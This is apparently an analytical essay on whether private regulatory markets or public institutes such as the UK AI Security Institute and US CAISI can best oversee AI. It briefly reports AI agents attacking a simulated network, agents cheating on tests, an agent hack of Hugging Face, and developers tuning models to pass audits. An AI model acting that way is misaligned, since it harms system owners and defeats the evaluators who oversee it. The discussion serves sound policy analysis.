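For one of them, the institute built a simulated company network and had AI models try to break in and take it over. The attack takes 32 steps, and a model has to use information from earlier steps to complete later ones. When limited to 10 million tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes), OpenAI's GPT-4o, from 2024, completed an average of 1.7 steps, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed 9.8. With 100 million tokens, the best attempt in that study completed 22 steps. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became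 the first model to complete all 32, which it did in three of ten attempts.

The result shows a large improvement that a quiz about computer security might have missed. It does not show that the model could take over a well-guarded company, because the simulated network had no defenders. Designing such a test requires people who understand both network attacks and AI agents, the kind of expertise that governments supposedly cannot get.

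The larger token allowance also matters for regulation. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports that the institute warned at a July briefing that developers and policymakers may underestimate models if they test them cheaply, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive". Ten attempts with 100 million tokens each use a billion tokens, as many as 100 attempts with the smaller allowance. A regulator could employ excellent engineers and still miss a danger because it could not afford to run the test for long enough. This applies to public and private regulators alike, but a private regulator that competes on price would also have a reason to stop early.

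Developers value the AI Security Institute enough to give it unreleased models, and Google DeepMind has agreed to expand its joint research with the institute. Outside researchers can also use the first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which is based on two years of the institute's tests. But it is hard to tell how often those tests change a developer's plans.

### The American centre's political problems

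The United States also attracted experts at first. Hadfield and Clark mention Paul Christiano, who had worked on AI alignment at OpenAI and founded a nonprofit research centre before he became head of AI safety at the American institute in 2024. The institute, which later became CAISI, is housed in the standards agency NIST. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* lists ordinary federal jobs and arrangements for guest researchers, who could help with a single project without giving up a better-paid career.

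CAISI has also done serious technical work. In April 2026 it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, and its researchers have studied how AI agents cheat on tests. NIST also reports an agreement to support AI evaluation by the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for other federal agencies. The agreement gives a non-specialist agency some access to CAISI's expertise.

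But CAISI has much less money than its British counterpart. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, puts CAISI's allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British budget. IFP, a think tank, puts its operating budget at $15 million and considers that too small for the centre's responsibilities. With $10 million a year, CAISI could support about a dozen technical staff if it spent its money as the British institute does. It would have trouble running many of the expensive tests that the British researchers recommend.

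CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the government hired one and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, left after three months (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Arvind Raman, who runs NIST, then became acting director as well. By November CAISI had lost other staff and been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and it still had no permanent director.

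It is also unclear whether CAISI can publish what it finds. In June Senator Budd wrote to two White House officials about reports that somebody had ordered it to stop publishing its evaluations of frontier models (*CAISI Letter*, 2026). By November it had stopped publishing them. But NIST still listed an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in mid-June, so the centre seems to have published at least some work that summer. Experts who cannot publish may still be able to advise the government, but outsiders cannot check their advice, and other researchers may be less willing to join.

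In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which relays a report by The Information. They would work under Michael Kratsios, the president's science policy director, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official said the centre's leaders needed to be closer to decisions about AI. Critics told the Associated Press that officials might change or suppress findings to please the industry, while others hoped the centre would gain influence and money. Both could happen, because the president's advisers would see test results sooner and would also have more opportunity to decide who else saw them.

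In June, a House committee approved a bill to establish CAISI in law and authorize funding for it (Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026)). The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, who is also a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, proposed an amendment to raise the amount to $100 million. He withdrew it because, FedScoop reports, he thought it was impossible to know yet what the centre would need. The committee's senior Democrat said she would have supported the amendment. Even if the bill passes, Congress will have to provide the money separately.

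Fixed pay scales and slow hiring may make all this worse, but they do not explain why a government would fire a director within days or stop its experts from publishing. Opposition from the companies does not seem to be the main obstacle either, since OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. The American case therefore supports a different version of the first premise, that government can hire experts but may not protect them from changes in political priorities. A private regulator would have its own income and could keep its director when an administration changed. But it would still need a licence, which officials could threaten to revoke if they wanted to silence it.

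### Whether other governments could copy Britain

The United States could probably copy most of the British approach. It has more AI experts to recruit from, and most of the leading developers are American, so they have good reason to stay on good terms with its government. It would need to spend more and let a director serve for longer than a few months, since CAISI lost two directors in four months. Support from the top of government may be the hardest thing to copy. In Britain, this support has lasted through two changes of prime minister and changes in the institute's own leadership. The British government also kept Leung's expertise when she gave up her post as chief technology officer in September 2026. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced her new roles as the institute's vice-chair and a security adviser to the government's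 AI taskforce.

Unlike the British institute, the EU AI Office has to apply a law, so it needs lawyers, economists and policy officers as well as technology specialists. The European Commission said in 2025 that the office employed more than 125 people, but that total includes all of these roles and is not comparable with the British institute's 100 technical staff. The Commission also has to hire under common EU staff rules, which leave less room for a special allowance or a start-up's hiring methods.

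On the other hand, the EU has less need to persuade companies to cooperate, because the AI Act lets the Commission demand documents about a general-purpose model, evaluate the model itself and fine the provider. The AI Office has also drawn on outside expertise. Companies, academics and civil society groups took part over several months when it organized the writing of a code of practice for general-purpose models. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft were among the first to sign the code in 2025. Such a consultation can help a government write good rules, but enforcing them still requires permanent staff who can tell whether a company's tests are any good.

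### Testing without the power to regulate

The British and American bodies test models but do not regulate developers. Neither country requires companies to use the tests or meet the standards that its government experts develop. A British developer, or an American one that sells in Britain, can decide which unreleased models to share and how much help to give the testers. Governments can test models that anyone can download, such as DeepSeek's, without the developer's permission.

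Soon after Labour took office in July 2024, Peter Kyle, then Britain's science secretary, raised the idea of giving the institute a basis in statute. But when a member of the House of Lords asked in October 2025 whether it would get binding regulatory functions, the minister began his reply by stressing the institute's scientific research (Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025)). In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, the chair of the Commons science committee was still asking, in a letter, whether voluntary commitments were enough and what companies had to report about such incidents (the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026)).

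These limits restrict what we can infer about the first premise from the institute. Its researchers joined a scientific organization that companies were willing to help. If they had to impose fines and defend them in court, some might leave, and companies might share less. Ball similarly argues that developers would tell a neutral private body more than they would tell the government. The institute shows that the British state can hire people who know how to test a frontier model, but does not quite prove that the same people would work for a regulator, or learn as much if they did.

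A legal right of access would solve part of the problem by letting officials inspect models that developers would rather keep private. But officials would still depend on the developer to explain how it had trained the model and where its safeguards were weakest, and people who fear a penalty tend to answer only what they are asked. Private regulators that can fine their clients would face the same difficulty.

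Public and private regulators that hire from industry also risk conflicts of interest. The chair of the Commons science committee complained of a clear conflict because Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, had taken a lobbying role at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research. Clifford's case does not involve the institute's staff, but it illustrates a risk of fixed-term recruitment, which works partly because people can go back to industry. An official who hopes to work for a developer in two years has some reason not to annoy it. A longer ban on taking such jobs would reduce the conflict but make the official's post harder to fill.

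### Expertise in the rest of government

The British institute has concentrated expertise in one place, and much less of it has reached other parts of the state. GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* reports that training developed at the institute has reached more than 400 civil servants. That is fewer than one in a thousand of Britain's roughly half a million civil servants. The training is probably enough to help some departments ask better questions, but a short course will not enable a financial supervisor to inspect a bank's AI system. One of the training's designers also warned that public institutions were adding AI safety staff more slowly than companies were expanding their research.

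Parliament has not gained much direct help either. In July 2026 the Commons business committee asked to meet the institute for an inquiry into AI and work. Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained in September that the institute took almost two months to respond and then offered a date when members would be away. This may have been an ordinary administrative failure, but it shows that legislators do not automatically become better informed when the government employs experts. MPs need those experts' time, and the institute works mainly for ministers.

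The lack of expertise elsewhere matters because Hadfield and Clark want private regulators for far more than frontier models, including banks, self-driving cars and medical devices. If a country had 50 agencies that each needed 20 AI specialists, it would have to find 1,000, ten times the technical staff of the British institute, and most of the jobs would be less glamorous than the institute's. A central team could help several agencies, but it would know less than each agency's own specialists about how a hospital or a bank works.

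The first premise therefore looks weaker for frontier AI than for the rest of the economy. A single institute can follow the handful of frontier developers, and its access to their models helps it recruit. An agency that oversees thousands of ordinary businesses needs many more experts and has less to offer them. This is a problem for proposals such as Ball's and the FRONTIER Act, which would use private bodies mainly at the frontier, where the British government has had the most success in building its own expertise.

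### Whether public engineers would innovate

Even if governments can recruit AI experts, Hadfield and Clark also doubt that engineers on a public payroll would invent much. They argue that governments "are not designed to take the risks, financial and otherwise", that this kind of innovation requires. A private company can attract investors who back several competing ideas and expect most of them to fail. A minister who funded ten testing methods and saw eight fail might have to explain the waste to Parliament.

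The British institute is a partial counterexample. Its founders took a risk on a new kind of organization, and its engineers have since built new tests, along with testing tools that others can use. They could not hope to sell shares in a successful method, so they must have had other motives, such as curiosity, professional reputation or concern about what AI might do. Such motives also drive much university research. Profit could attract more people and money to the problem, as Hadfield and Clark argue, but they are wrong if they mean that publicly employed engineers will not innovate at all.

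They also cite a 2024 estimate that only 2% of AI research concerns safety. This supports their view that society invests too little in methods of oversight, but it doesn't show whether a government should respond by creating a market or by funding more public research. Britain spends £66 million a year on its institute, far too little to show how much a public institute could invent with a frontier company's budget.

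Hadfield and Clark could draw stronger support from the American experience than they do. An engineer at CAISI has less incentive to invent a better test because superiors may refuse to publish the results, or a new director may have different priorities. A licensed private regulator could keep working on the test through a change of government if its clients were willing to pay for it. But those clients would include the developers whose models the test might show to be dangerous, and they may prefer a regulator that spends its research budget on making existing tests cheaper.

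## Whether private standard-setters and certifiers are faster than public bodies

Regulators write a first set of requirements, revise it when the technology changes, and check whether companies comply. They can do these three jobs at very different speeds. The case for private regulators depends most on fast revision, because AI changes quickly. But the best evidence is about writing the first rules, which private bodies have recently done more slowly than public ones.

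### Writing the first rule

The EU AI Act leaves much of its technical detail to CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards bodies. The standards they write at the European Commission's request are called harmonised standards. The law presumes that a company following one of these standards complies with the matching part of the Act, but only once the Commission has reviewed the finished standard and listed it in the EU's Official Journal.

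In May 2023, the Commission asked for standards on high-risk AI to be ready by April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). Only one standard was finished by the time of that update. Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital rules, lists it as adopted on 12 July 2026 and legally effective from 14 October.

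Public bodies produced comparable texts much faster:

| Text | Who wrote it | Starting point | Result | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First European standard for high-risk AI | CEN and CENELEC | Commission's request, May 2023 | Adopted July 2026 | 38 months |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | Experts convened by the EU AI Office | Chairs named, September 2024 | Published July 2025 | 9 months |
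| Chinese safety standard for generative AI | National standards committee | Government rules took effect, August 2023 | Published February 2024 | 6 months |
| American risk guidance for generative AI | NIST | Executive order, October 2023 | First draft, April 2024 | 6 months |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to CEN and CENELEC. The code of practice is voluntary and covers a few companies that make similar products, while the European standards have to work for software that screens job applicants, tools for the police and parts of power grids. NIST's guidance is also voluntary, and a draft is easier to produce than a finished standard.

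The code also left some difficult work for later. One of its commitments requires a developer to decide who in the company is responsible for overseeing, owning, monitoring and checking the most serious risks. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets this commitment as lawyers interpret statutes, and adds a checklist for developers. The paper came out in October 2026, fifteen months after the code, so a public office can publish quickly and still leave companies unsure what to do.

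China's standard is more specific. According to Hadfield and Clark, it requires a developer to keep a library of at least 10,000 keywords and a bank of at least 2,000 questions for testing what its model generates. The developer also needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer, which testers use to check the 95% and 5% limits on refusals. But refusals are easy to count, and the Chinese government had already decided which subjects it wanted models to avoid. A test of whether a model could help somebody make a biological weapon would take longer for either a public or a private body to design.

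The finished European standard, EN 18286, contains less of this kind of detail. It covers the quality management system that a provider of high-risk AI must have, including governance, documentation and control over a system's life cycle. The standard gives companies a clearer way to comply, since providers who use it are presumed to meet Article 17, the Act's rule on quality management, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026). But the first standard to be finished, after three years of work, was a management standard, the kind Hadfield and Clark complain about.

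Private bodies can write standards faster when they don't set a pass mark. ISO published its AI management standard, ISO/IEC 42001, in December 2023, although work on it had begun before ChatGPT appeared. The organization that grew out of Underwriters Laboratories published UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles, in April 2020. Under UL 4600, a company makes a structured argument, supported by evidence, that its vehicle is safe. The standard sets no maximum crash rate, so the people writing it did not have to agree on one.

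### Why consensus takes so long

Smith, who writes about AI standards on Substack, attributes the European delay to the complexity of the subject, the standards bodies' limited resources and the need for consensus. JTC 21, the committee in charge, is one of the largest and most diverse Europe has had. It also could not simply adopt international standards, because the AI Act contains requirements they do not cover.

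More staff would help with complexity but would not necessarily speed up consensus. Joseph Farrell and Timothy Simcoe modelled this problem in their 2012 article *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization*. Two sides each want the committee to adopt their own proposal, and neither can pay the other to give way, so both wait. The delay has some value because a side with a better proposal has more reason to hold out, which makes that proposal more likely to win.

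A simplified version, which ignores differences in quality, shows how the stakes affect the delay. Suppose each of two companies would gain €24 million more from its own proposal than from its rival's, and each month of delay costs each company €1 million. A company breaks even by waiting another month if there is a 1 in 24 chance that its rival will give way in that month. If both companies give way at this rate, the dispute lasts twelve months on average. If winning were worth only €6 million more than losing, the average would be three months.

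Simcoe tested the link between commercial stakes and delay in another 2012 article, *Standard Setting Committees*. It covers the years 1993 to 2003 at the Internet Engineering Task Force, a private body that writes many of the internet's technical standards. During this period the internet became a large business, and agreeing on new standards took longer. Simcoe measured commercial interest by the mix of company and academic participants in each working group. He then compared proposed standards with documents that the task force published but did not endorse as standards, and that required less agreement.

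He concluded that conflicts between companies over who would benefit help explain the slowdown. The projects may also have become more technically complicated, but that should have delayed both kinds of document. His evidence comes from standards that let computers work together, where everybody gains from a common standard. Safety standards may be even harder to agree on, since a company that dislikes a proposed test may prefer no standard at all.

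Farrell and Simcoe also found that a neutral outsider who breaks deadlocks can improve the outcome, even without knowing which proposal is better. The EU AI Office played a similar role when it organized the code of practice. Companies could comment on drafts, but the text did not need every company's approval.

CEN and CENELEC eventually moved in the same direction, deciding in October 2025 to let a small group of experts finish six of the most delayed drafts. They would also skip the final vote on a standard if a public consultation had gone well, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). They hoped to have the main standards ready by the last quarter of 2026.

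Several members of the technical committee warned that these shortcuts could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences, according to the law firm CMS. A file from the European Ombudsman, the EU's watchdog for maladministration, describes a complainant who had already questioned the Commission about transparency in the standards bodies and the range of experts on the AI committee. In November 2026, the ombudswoman asked the Commission to improve transparency, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

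A private regulator could avoid most of this delay because it needs only the indirect consent of the government that licenses it. But much of its speed would come from consulting fewer people. That may be acceptable when choosing between methods of testing a model for security flaws, but it is less acceptable when choosing between definitions of fairness, which Hadfield and Clark would rather leave to the government anyway.

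### The cost of waiting for the standards

In July 2026 the delay led the EU to adopt the "Digital Omnibus on AI", a law that postponed the duties for high-risk systems. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* puts the postponement at sixteen months for listed uses such as hiring and twelve months for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The public will wait until December 2027 or August 2028 for protections that Parliament and the member states agreed in 2024.

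Public bodies deserve some of the blame. The opening of the European Union's new law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), mentions the slow creation of national arrangements for supervising AI and assessing compliance, as well as the late standards. National Law Review's *What to Know About the European Commission’s Draft Guidelines* reports that member states struggled to appoint enforcers.

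The Commission was also late. It was due to publish guidelines on which systems count as high-risk by 2 February 2026, but did not open a consultation on a draft until 19 May. The industry group Chamber of Progress argued that companies should get "the same breathing room" that policymakers had given themselves, as quoted in IAPP's *European Commission misses deadline for AI Act guidance on high-risk systems*.

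These public delays were shorter than those of the standards bodies, but they could also affect a regulatory market. Private regulators cannot design requirements until they know which companies they cover and which outcomes they must achieve, so their own speed does not help much if the government takes three years to decide.

### Revising a rule

A body that is slow to write a rule may still revise it quickly, since the second version can keep most of the first. CEN and CENELEC plan to save time this way. If they skip the final vote on a standard, they will address comments from the consultation in the next version, which the committee will start as soon as the first is published. The standard comes out sooner, but companies may have to follow requirements that commenters have already shown to be flawed.

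Private bodies differ greatly in how often they revise their standards. ISO reviews each standard at least every five years, so it may not review its AI management standard until 2028. UL 4600 had a second edition in 2022 and a third in 2023. The organization behind UL 4600 also uses a consensus process, so consensus does not always prevent quick revision.

Standards owned by a single company should be the easiest to change. For example, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up founded to combine standards, audits and insurance for AI, introduced its AIUC-1 standard for AI agents in 2025 and promises to update it every quarter. A consensus body could not easily match that pace. But customers can infer little from the schedule about how much each update will change, and an update that adds a test for a new attack is worth more than one that rewords ten old requirements.

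AIUC-1 is probably closer than an ISO standard to what Hadfield and Clark have in mind, because its owner can act alone and has to win customers. Those customers are mostly businesses that want to show their own buyers that an AI agent is reliable, so they have a commercial reason to want a demanding standard. A company that must hire a private regulator, as Hadfield and Clark propose, may not have that reason. Their proposal also requires private regulators to hold a licence that depends on achieving outcomes set by a government, and AIUC-1 has no such licence.

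Governments can sometimes revise quickly too. China turned its 2024 safety standard into a full national standard in April 2025, fourteen months after the original. The European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus in November 2025, and Parliament and the Council adopted it less than eight months later. Much of it only moved deadlines, which is easier than writing technical requirements. But it also banned AI systems made to produce intimate images of people without their consent, in response to the widespread problem of "nudification" apps.

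Legislatures update rules when a problem gets enough political attention, whereas a private regulator could make many small changes that no politician would notice. For frontier AI, these small changes may matter more than new laws. A method of getting past a model's safeguards can spread within days, and a regulator has to add it to the tests before many people use it.

The European standards illustrate Bone's worry that public approval slows private rules down. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission examines the substance of each harmonised standard before giving it legal effect. For EN 18286, this examination took three months. If a private regulator revised its requirements every three months and each revision waited three months for approval, its clients would always be working to the previous version. The after-the-fact audits that Hadfield and Clark propose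 would avoid this delay.

Private regulators may also be quicker to remove requirements than to add them. Suppose a regulator discovers that a test costing each client $200,000 a year is obsolete. Dropping the test will please its clients and may attract new ones. If the regulator instead discovers that it needs a new test at the same price, it will have to explain the extra cost to clients who can switch to a competitor. The threat of losing its licence could push it to add the test, but only if officials would notice that the test was missing.

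### Certifying companies

Europe also has long experience with private certifiers. A "notified body", usually a private company, has to certify most medical devices that carry more than a low risk before the manufacturer can sell them. National authorities approve these bodies, and the manufacturer chooses one and pays its fees, much as it would in a regulatory market.

Private certifiers have a poor record on speed. The EU adopted stricter rules for medical devices in 2017 and applied them from May 2021. Manufacturers had to replace certificates issued under the old rules, most of which were due to expire by May 2024. By October 2022, the certifiers, known as notified bodies, had received 8,120 applications under the new rules and issued 1,990 certificates, about one for every four applications. A certificate typically took 13 to 18 months. In 2023 the EU postponed the deadlines to the end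 of 2027 or 2028, depending on the device, because it feared that hospitals would run out of equipment.

This doesn't show that public inspectors would have been faster. The new rules required more evidence than the old ones, and many manufacturers applied late or with incomplete files. Governments also caused part of the shortage, since a notified body had to complete a long approval process before it could certify anything under the new rules. Fewer than 40 had done so by the end of 2022. Similarly, the US government limited competition by being slow to recognize rivals to Underwriters Laboratories.

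The delays undermine the idea that the market will supply enough certifiers once the law creates demand for them. Manufacturers needed certificates to stay in business and had known about the new rules for years, so investors had good reason to expand the notified bodies. But training people to assess a heart valve takes time, and a certifier that hired unqualified staff would risk losing its approval.

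The US Food and Drug Administration, a public agency, aims to decide on most medical devices that resemble existing ones within 90 days. Industry fees pay part of the cost. The clock stops while the agency waits for information from the manufacturer, and the review is often less demanding than a European certification, so we cannot compare the figures directly. Still, they suggest that public reviewers need not be slower than private certifiers when they have staff and a deadline.

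A compulsory market for AI regulators could face a similar queue. Suppose 1,000 companies must each sign up with one of five private regulators, and each regulator can complete 40 initial assessments a year. Together they would complete 200 a year, so the last company would wait five years. The government could let companies operate while they waited, but then many would go unchecked. It could also postpone the deadline, as the EU did for medical devices.

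The AI Act reduces this problem by letting most providers of high-risk AI assess themselves. Where a product already needs outside certification, as many medical devices do, its AI will generally need outside assessment too. Self-assessment is much faster than waiting for a certifier, but it lacks the independent check that private regulators are supposed to provide.

Frontier AI has too few developers for a long queue to form, since five regulators could assess five companies at once. The length of each assessment is a bigger problem, because a developer may release several models a year. If an assessment took fifteen months, the developer would often replace the model before the regulator finished. But a fast assessment could miss dangers that appear only after long and expensive tests, as the British AI Security Institute has warned. A private regulator has no obvious way to avoid this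 tradeoff, except perhaps by inventing better tests.

### Hadfield and Clark's reply

Hadfield and Clark treat reliance on standards bodies such as CEN, CENELEC and ISO as one of the mistakes that regulatory markets are meant to correct, so they would not accept these bodies as examples of their scheme. A standards body holds no licence that it could lose if its standards fail to protect the public, and nobody has to buy its services as a regulator.

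They accept that standards bodies face some competition. They describe ISO's AI standards as only one contribution to "the pool of competing alternative standards" that companies might adopt, and say competition may make the standards more detailed over time. But they think competition cannot make the bodies answer to the public, so they add government licences.

The European delays are weak direct evidence against regulatory markets. CEN and CENELEC are slow largely because so many participants have to agree, and a private regulator would not need that agreement. But if standards bodies are that different from private regulators, the quick revisions of UL 4600 are also weak evidence that private regulators would be fast. Notified bodies are a closer comparison, and they have been slow. Governments approve them, they compete for clients, and many manufacturers must hire them, although they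 do not write the requirements.

Hadfield and Clark could still argue that a private regulator that both writes and enforces its requirements would learn of problems sooner, and would lose clients to rivals if it kept them waiting. This is plausible, but the argument rests mainly on incentives because no government has yet run such a scheme for AI. The bodies that come closest to showing real speed are China's national committee and the EU AI Office, which are public, and the owner of AIUC-1, which is private. All three can decide without getting everyone affected to agree.

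That makes the speed argument weaker for frontier AI than for the rest of the economy. A public office can consult a handful of developers and publish a code within a year. If the law allowed, it could also update the tests between editions. It would struggle to do the same for every bank, hospital and employer that uses AI, because their problems differ. Several specialized private regulators could revise their requirements for these users in parallel, so one industry would not have to wait while an agency finished with another.

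## Whether competing private regulators would invent better oversight technology

Even a private regulator that can change its requirements in a week needs good tests. Many of those tests don't exist yet for frontier AI, which is Hadfield and Clark's main stated reason for wanting a market. Companies invest heavily in more capable AI because they expect to profit from it. Hadfield and Clark want to make better oversight profitable too, and see no evidence that oversight can catch up under existing approaches.

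### How a market could produce inventions

The argument is that a law requiring every AI company to hire a private regulator would assure investors that regulators will have paying customers, so they could fund start-ups that have no clients yet. They could also back several methods at once. Suppose ten start-ups each try a different way of detecting deception by AI models, and each has an independent 10% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 65%, compared with 10% for an agency that pursues a single method. A public research fund could also back all ten, so the advantage of private investment over public funding depends on Hadfield and Clark's view that governments tolerate failure badly.

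A market might also attract people who know how AI systems fail, most of whom work for the companies that build them. Clark and Hadfield suggested in 2019 that OpenAI's safety and policy team could become a start-up. The start-up would turn the team's research into regulatory tools, prove to governments that the tools worked, and sell its services to AI companies.

These people would bring practical knowledge. In Hadfield and Clark's example of medical devices, company staff might find a way to use simulated data instead of human trials to show that a device is safe. Their employers can already suggest such changes to the government, but officials are understandably wary of companies that lobby for different rules. An independent regulator that could earn money by solving a problem would have a reason to look for it, even if the company and the government agency both preferred to ignore it.

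Clark and Hadfield add that the competition has to continue. Standards bodies compete to have an industry adopt their standard, but the winner may then have little reason to improve. A private regulator, by contrast, could lose clients to a rival at any time.

This is a plausible account of how money and talent might enter the industry. Whether they would improve oversight depends on which inventions clients would pay for.

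### Cheaper checks and better checks

Suppose a regulator's test costs $2 million per model and finds 60% of serious flaws. An invention that halved the cost and still found 60% would let the regulator undercut its rivals immediately. One that found 90% at the same cost would bring in business only if the government noticed the extra flaws or clients wanted to know about them. A developer about to release a model may not want to know, since each flaw can mean repairs and delay. Hadfield and Clark expect regulators to compete on cost and not on quality, which suggests that the cheaper test would attract more investment.

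Cheaper checks can still be valuable. If the government can measure the outcome, as with car crashes, a regulator that achieves the required outcome at half the price has made progress. The same invention can often either cut costs or make checks more thorough. Software that finds flaws ten times as fast lets a regulator run the old search for a tenth of the price, or a search ten times as large for the old price. Competition pushes regulators to choose the cheaper search, so the market might develop a powerful tool and use it mainly to cut costs unless the government required a better outcome.

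If officials can't measure the outcome, a cheaper check may simply be a worse one. Clark and Hadfield mention research on the rating agency S&P, which recovered from a blow to its reputation by issuing more optimistic ratings than its competitors.

Copying also weakens the incentive to invent, as it does for private suppliers of contract law. Suppose a regulator with 20 clients spends $10 million on a new test and has to recover $500,000 from each. If a rival with 20 clients can copy the test for $1 million, it needs only $50,000 from each and can charge much less. The inventor would have to earn most of its money back before the copy appeared. Because AI changes quickly, a few months' head start might be worth a lot, but the inventor also has less time to recover the cost of a test that soon becomes obsolete.

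The inventor could keep the test secret, and there is a safety reason to do so. Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* lists "overfitting to audits" as a limitation of auditing, meaning that a developer may prepare a model for the tests it expects without making it safer in general. Carmakers did something similar when they built software that recognized an emissions test and cleaned up the exhaust only during the test. But if every regulator keeps its best tests secret, outside researchers can't check them and other regulators can't improve on them.

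### Bova, Di Stefano and Han's model

*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models whether private regulators would invest in good methods at all. It uses evolutionary game theory, which studies how strategies spread when people copy whoever is doing well. The published version (Bova, 2024) calls the regulators auditors but keeps the same structure.

The model has 50 private regulators and 50 AI companies. A government outside the game decides how to pay the regulators but cannot tell in advance which ones are good. The regulators move first, each choosing whether to invest in high-quality methods. In the main example, a high-quality regulator has a 60% chance of catching an unsafe company, and a low-quality one has no chance. Before any government payment, the high-quality regulator loses 1 unit of money and the low-quality one breaks even.

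The companies see what their regulator has chosen and then follow one of three strategies: always be safe, always be unsafe, or be safe only when the regulator is high-quality.

Companies race each other to develop a new AI capability. An unsafe company develops it faster but may cause a disaster and lose everything. If the regulator catches an unsafe company, it slows that company to half the speed of a safe one. In one example, skipping precautions makes a company 1.5 times as fast and brings a 60% risk of disaster. The prize is worth 100 when spread over the time safe development takes, and precautions cost 1.

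If both companies in a race are safe, each has an even chance of winning and gets 50 − 1 = 49 on average. If both are unsafe and the regulator is low-quality, each gets only 0.4 × 1.5 × 50 = 30, so both would be better off safe. But a safe company loses to an unsafe rival and ends up with −1, so it chooses to be unsafe too. Bova and colleagues call it a "dilemma zone" when society would prefer the companies to be safe but competition makes them unsafe.

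A high-quality regulator can change the outcome because it has a 60% chance of catching the unsafe rival. If it does, the safe company has a two-thirds chance of winning, so its average payoff rises to 0.6 × ⅔ × 100 − 1 = 39. Two unsafe companies under the same regulator would get about 25 each. Being safe is now the better choice whatever the rival does, so the regulator protects the public mainly by deterring companies and rarely has to catch one.

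### Bounties and vigilant incentives

The government can pay regulators a bounty for each unsafe company they catch. Alternatively, it can pay all regulators in advance and take the money back from those it later finds to have missed unsafe behaviour. Bova and colleagues call this second scheme a vigilant incentive. With a payment of 1.2, the regulators' average profits are as follows:

| What companies do | Bounty, high-quality regulator | Bounty, low-quality regulator | Vigilant, high-quality regulator | Vigilant, low-quality regulator |
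| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only if the regulator is high-quality | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

Under the bounty, a low-quality regulator earns more than a high-quality one whatever the companies do. A larger bounty would help only briefly. With a bounty of 3, a high-quality regulator would earn 0.6 × 3 − 1 = 0.8 while companies stayed unsafe. But the companies would see that it had invested and become safe. With nobody to catch, the regulator would lose 1 and stop investing, and the companies would become unsafe again.

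The vigilant incentive avoids this trap because the regulator gets paid for deterring companies. If companies are safe only under a high-quality regulator, a regulator that invests keeps its payment and earns 0.2, while one that doesn't invest has to return the money. In general, the payment g has to satisfy

g > (r_l − r_h) / (1 − p_l²)

where r_l and r_h are the profits of low-quality and high-quality regulators before the payment, and p_l is the chance that a low-quality regulator catches an unsafe company. The chance is squared apparently because the regulator has to catch both companies in the race to keep its money. With profits of 0 and −1 and no chance of a catch, the payment has to be more than 1. If a low-quality regulator caught half of the unsafe companies, the payment would have to exceed 1.33, since a regulator that had not invested would keep its money more often.

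Players in the model learn mostly by imitation rather than by working out the best strategy. Occasionally, a player compares itself with a randomly chosen peer, and the better the peer is doing, the more likely the player is to copy its strategy. Very rarely, a player tries something new. Bova and colleagues calculate how much time the market spends in each combination of strategies. With bounties, regulators in the dilemma zone settle on low quality and companies remain unsafe.

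With vigilant incentives, regulators in the dilemma zone often, but not always, choose high quality. If companies come to behave safely whatever the regulator does, a regulator can save money by neglecting its methods, and unsafe behaviour eventually returns. Mixing bounties with vigilant incentives makes things worse. The market still works if bounties make up 10% of the payments, but it fails at 20%.

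Technology companies already pay bounties to outsiders who find security flaws in their software, and these programmes work well. Bova explains that the companies run them voluntarily, want to find the flaws, and can usually fix them cheaply without facing a penalty. A government could accidentally create the harmful kind of bounty if it judged private regulators by how many violations they reported, because a regulator whose clients had all become safe would appear to be doing nothing.

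### The limits of the model

Hadfield and Clark's scheme is closer to the vigilant incentive than to the bounty. A private regulator would collect fees whether or not it caught anyone, and could lose its licence if the government found that it had missed too much. The resemblance is encouraging, but in the model the government always discovers what a low-quality regulator has missed. If the government discovered only a quarter of these failures, the payment needed to make investment worthwhile would rise from 1 to 4, because a regulator that had not invested would usually keep the money.

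The model also leaves out most of what matters about innovation. A regulator chooses between two fixed levels of quality, so it never invents a new method or copies a rival's. The regulators don't compete for clients either, because the model assigns companies to them. In a real market, a company that wanted to cut corners could look for a regulator that would not notice. Bova acknowledges that the model does not deal with what drives competition. The model supports the claim that well-designed payments can make private regulators invest, but it does not test whether competition would do so.

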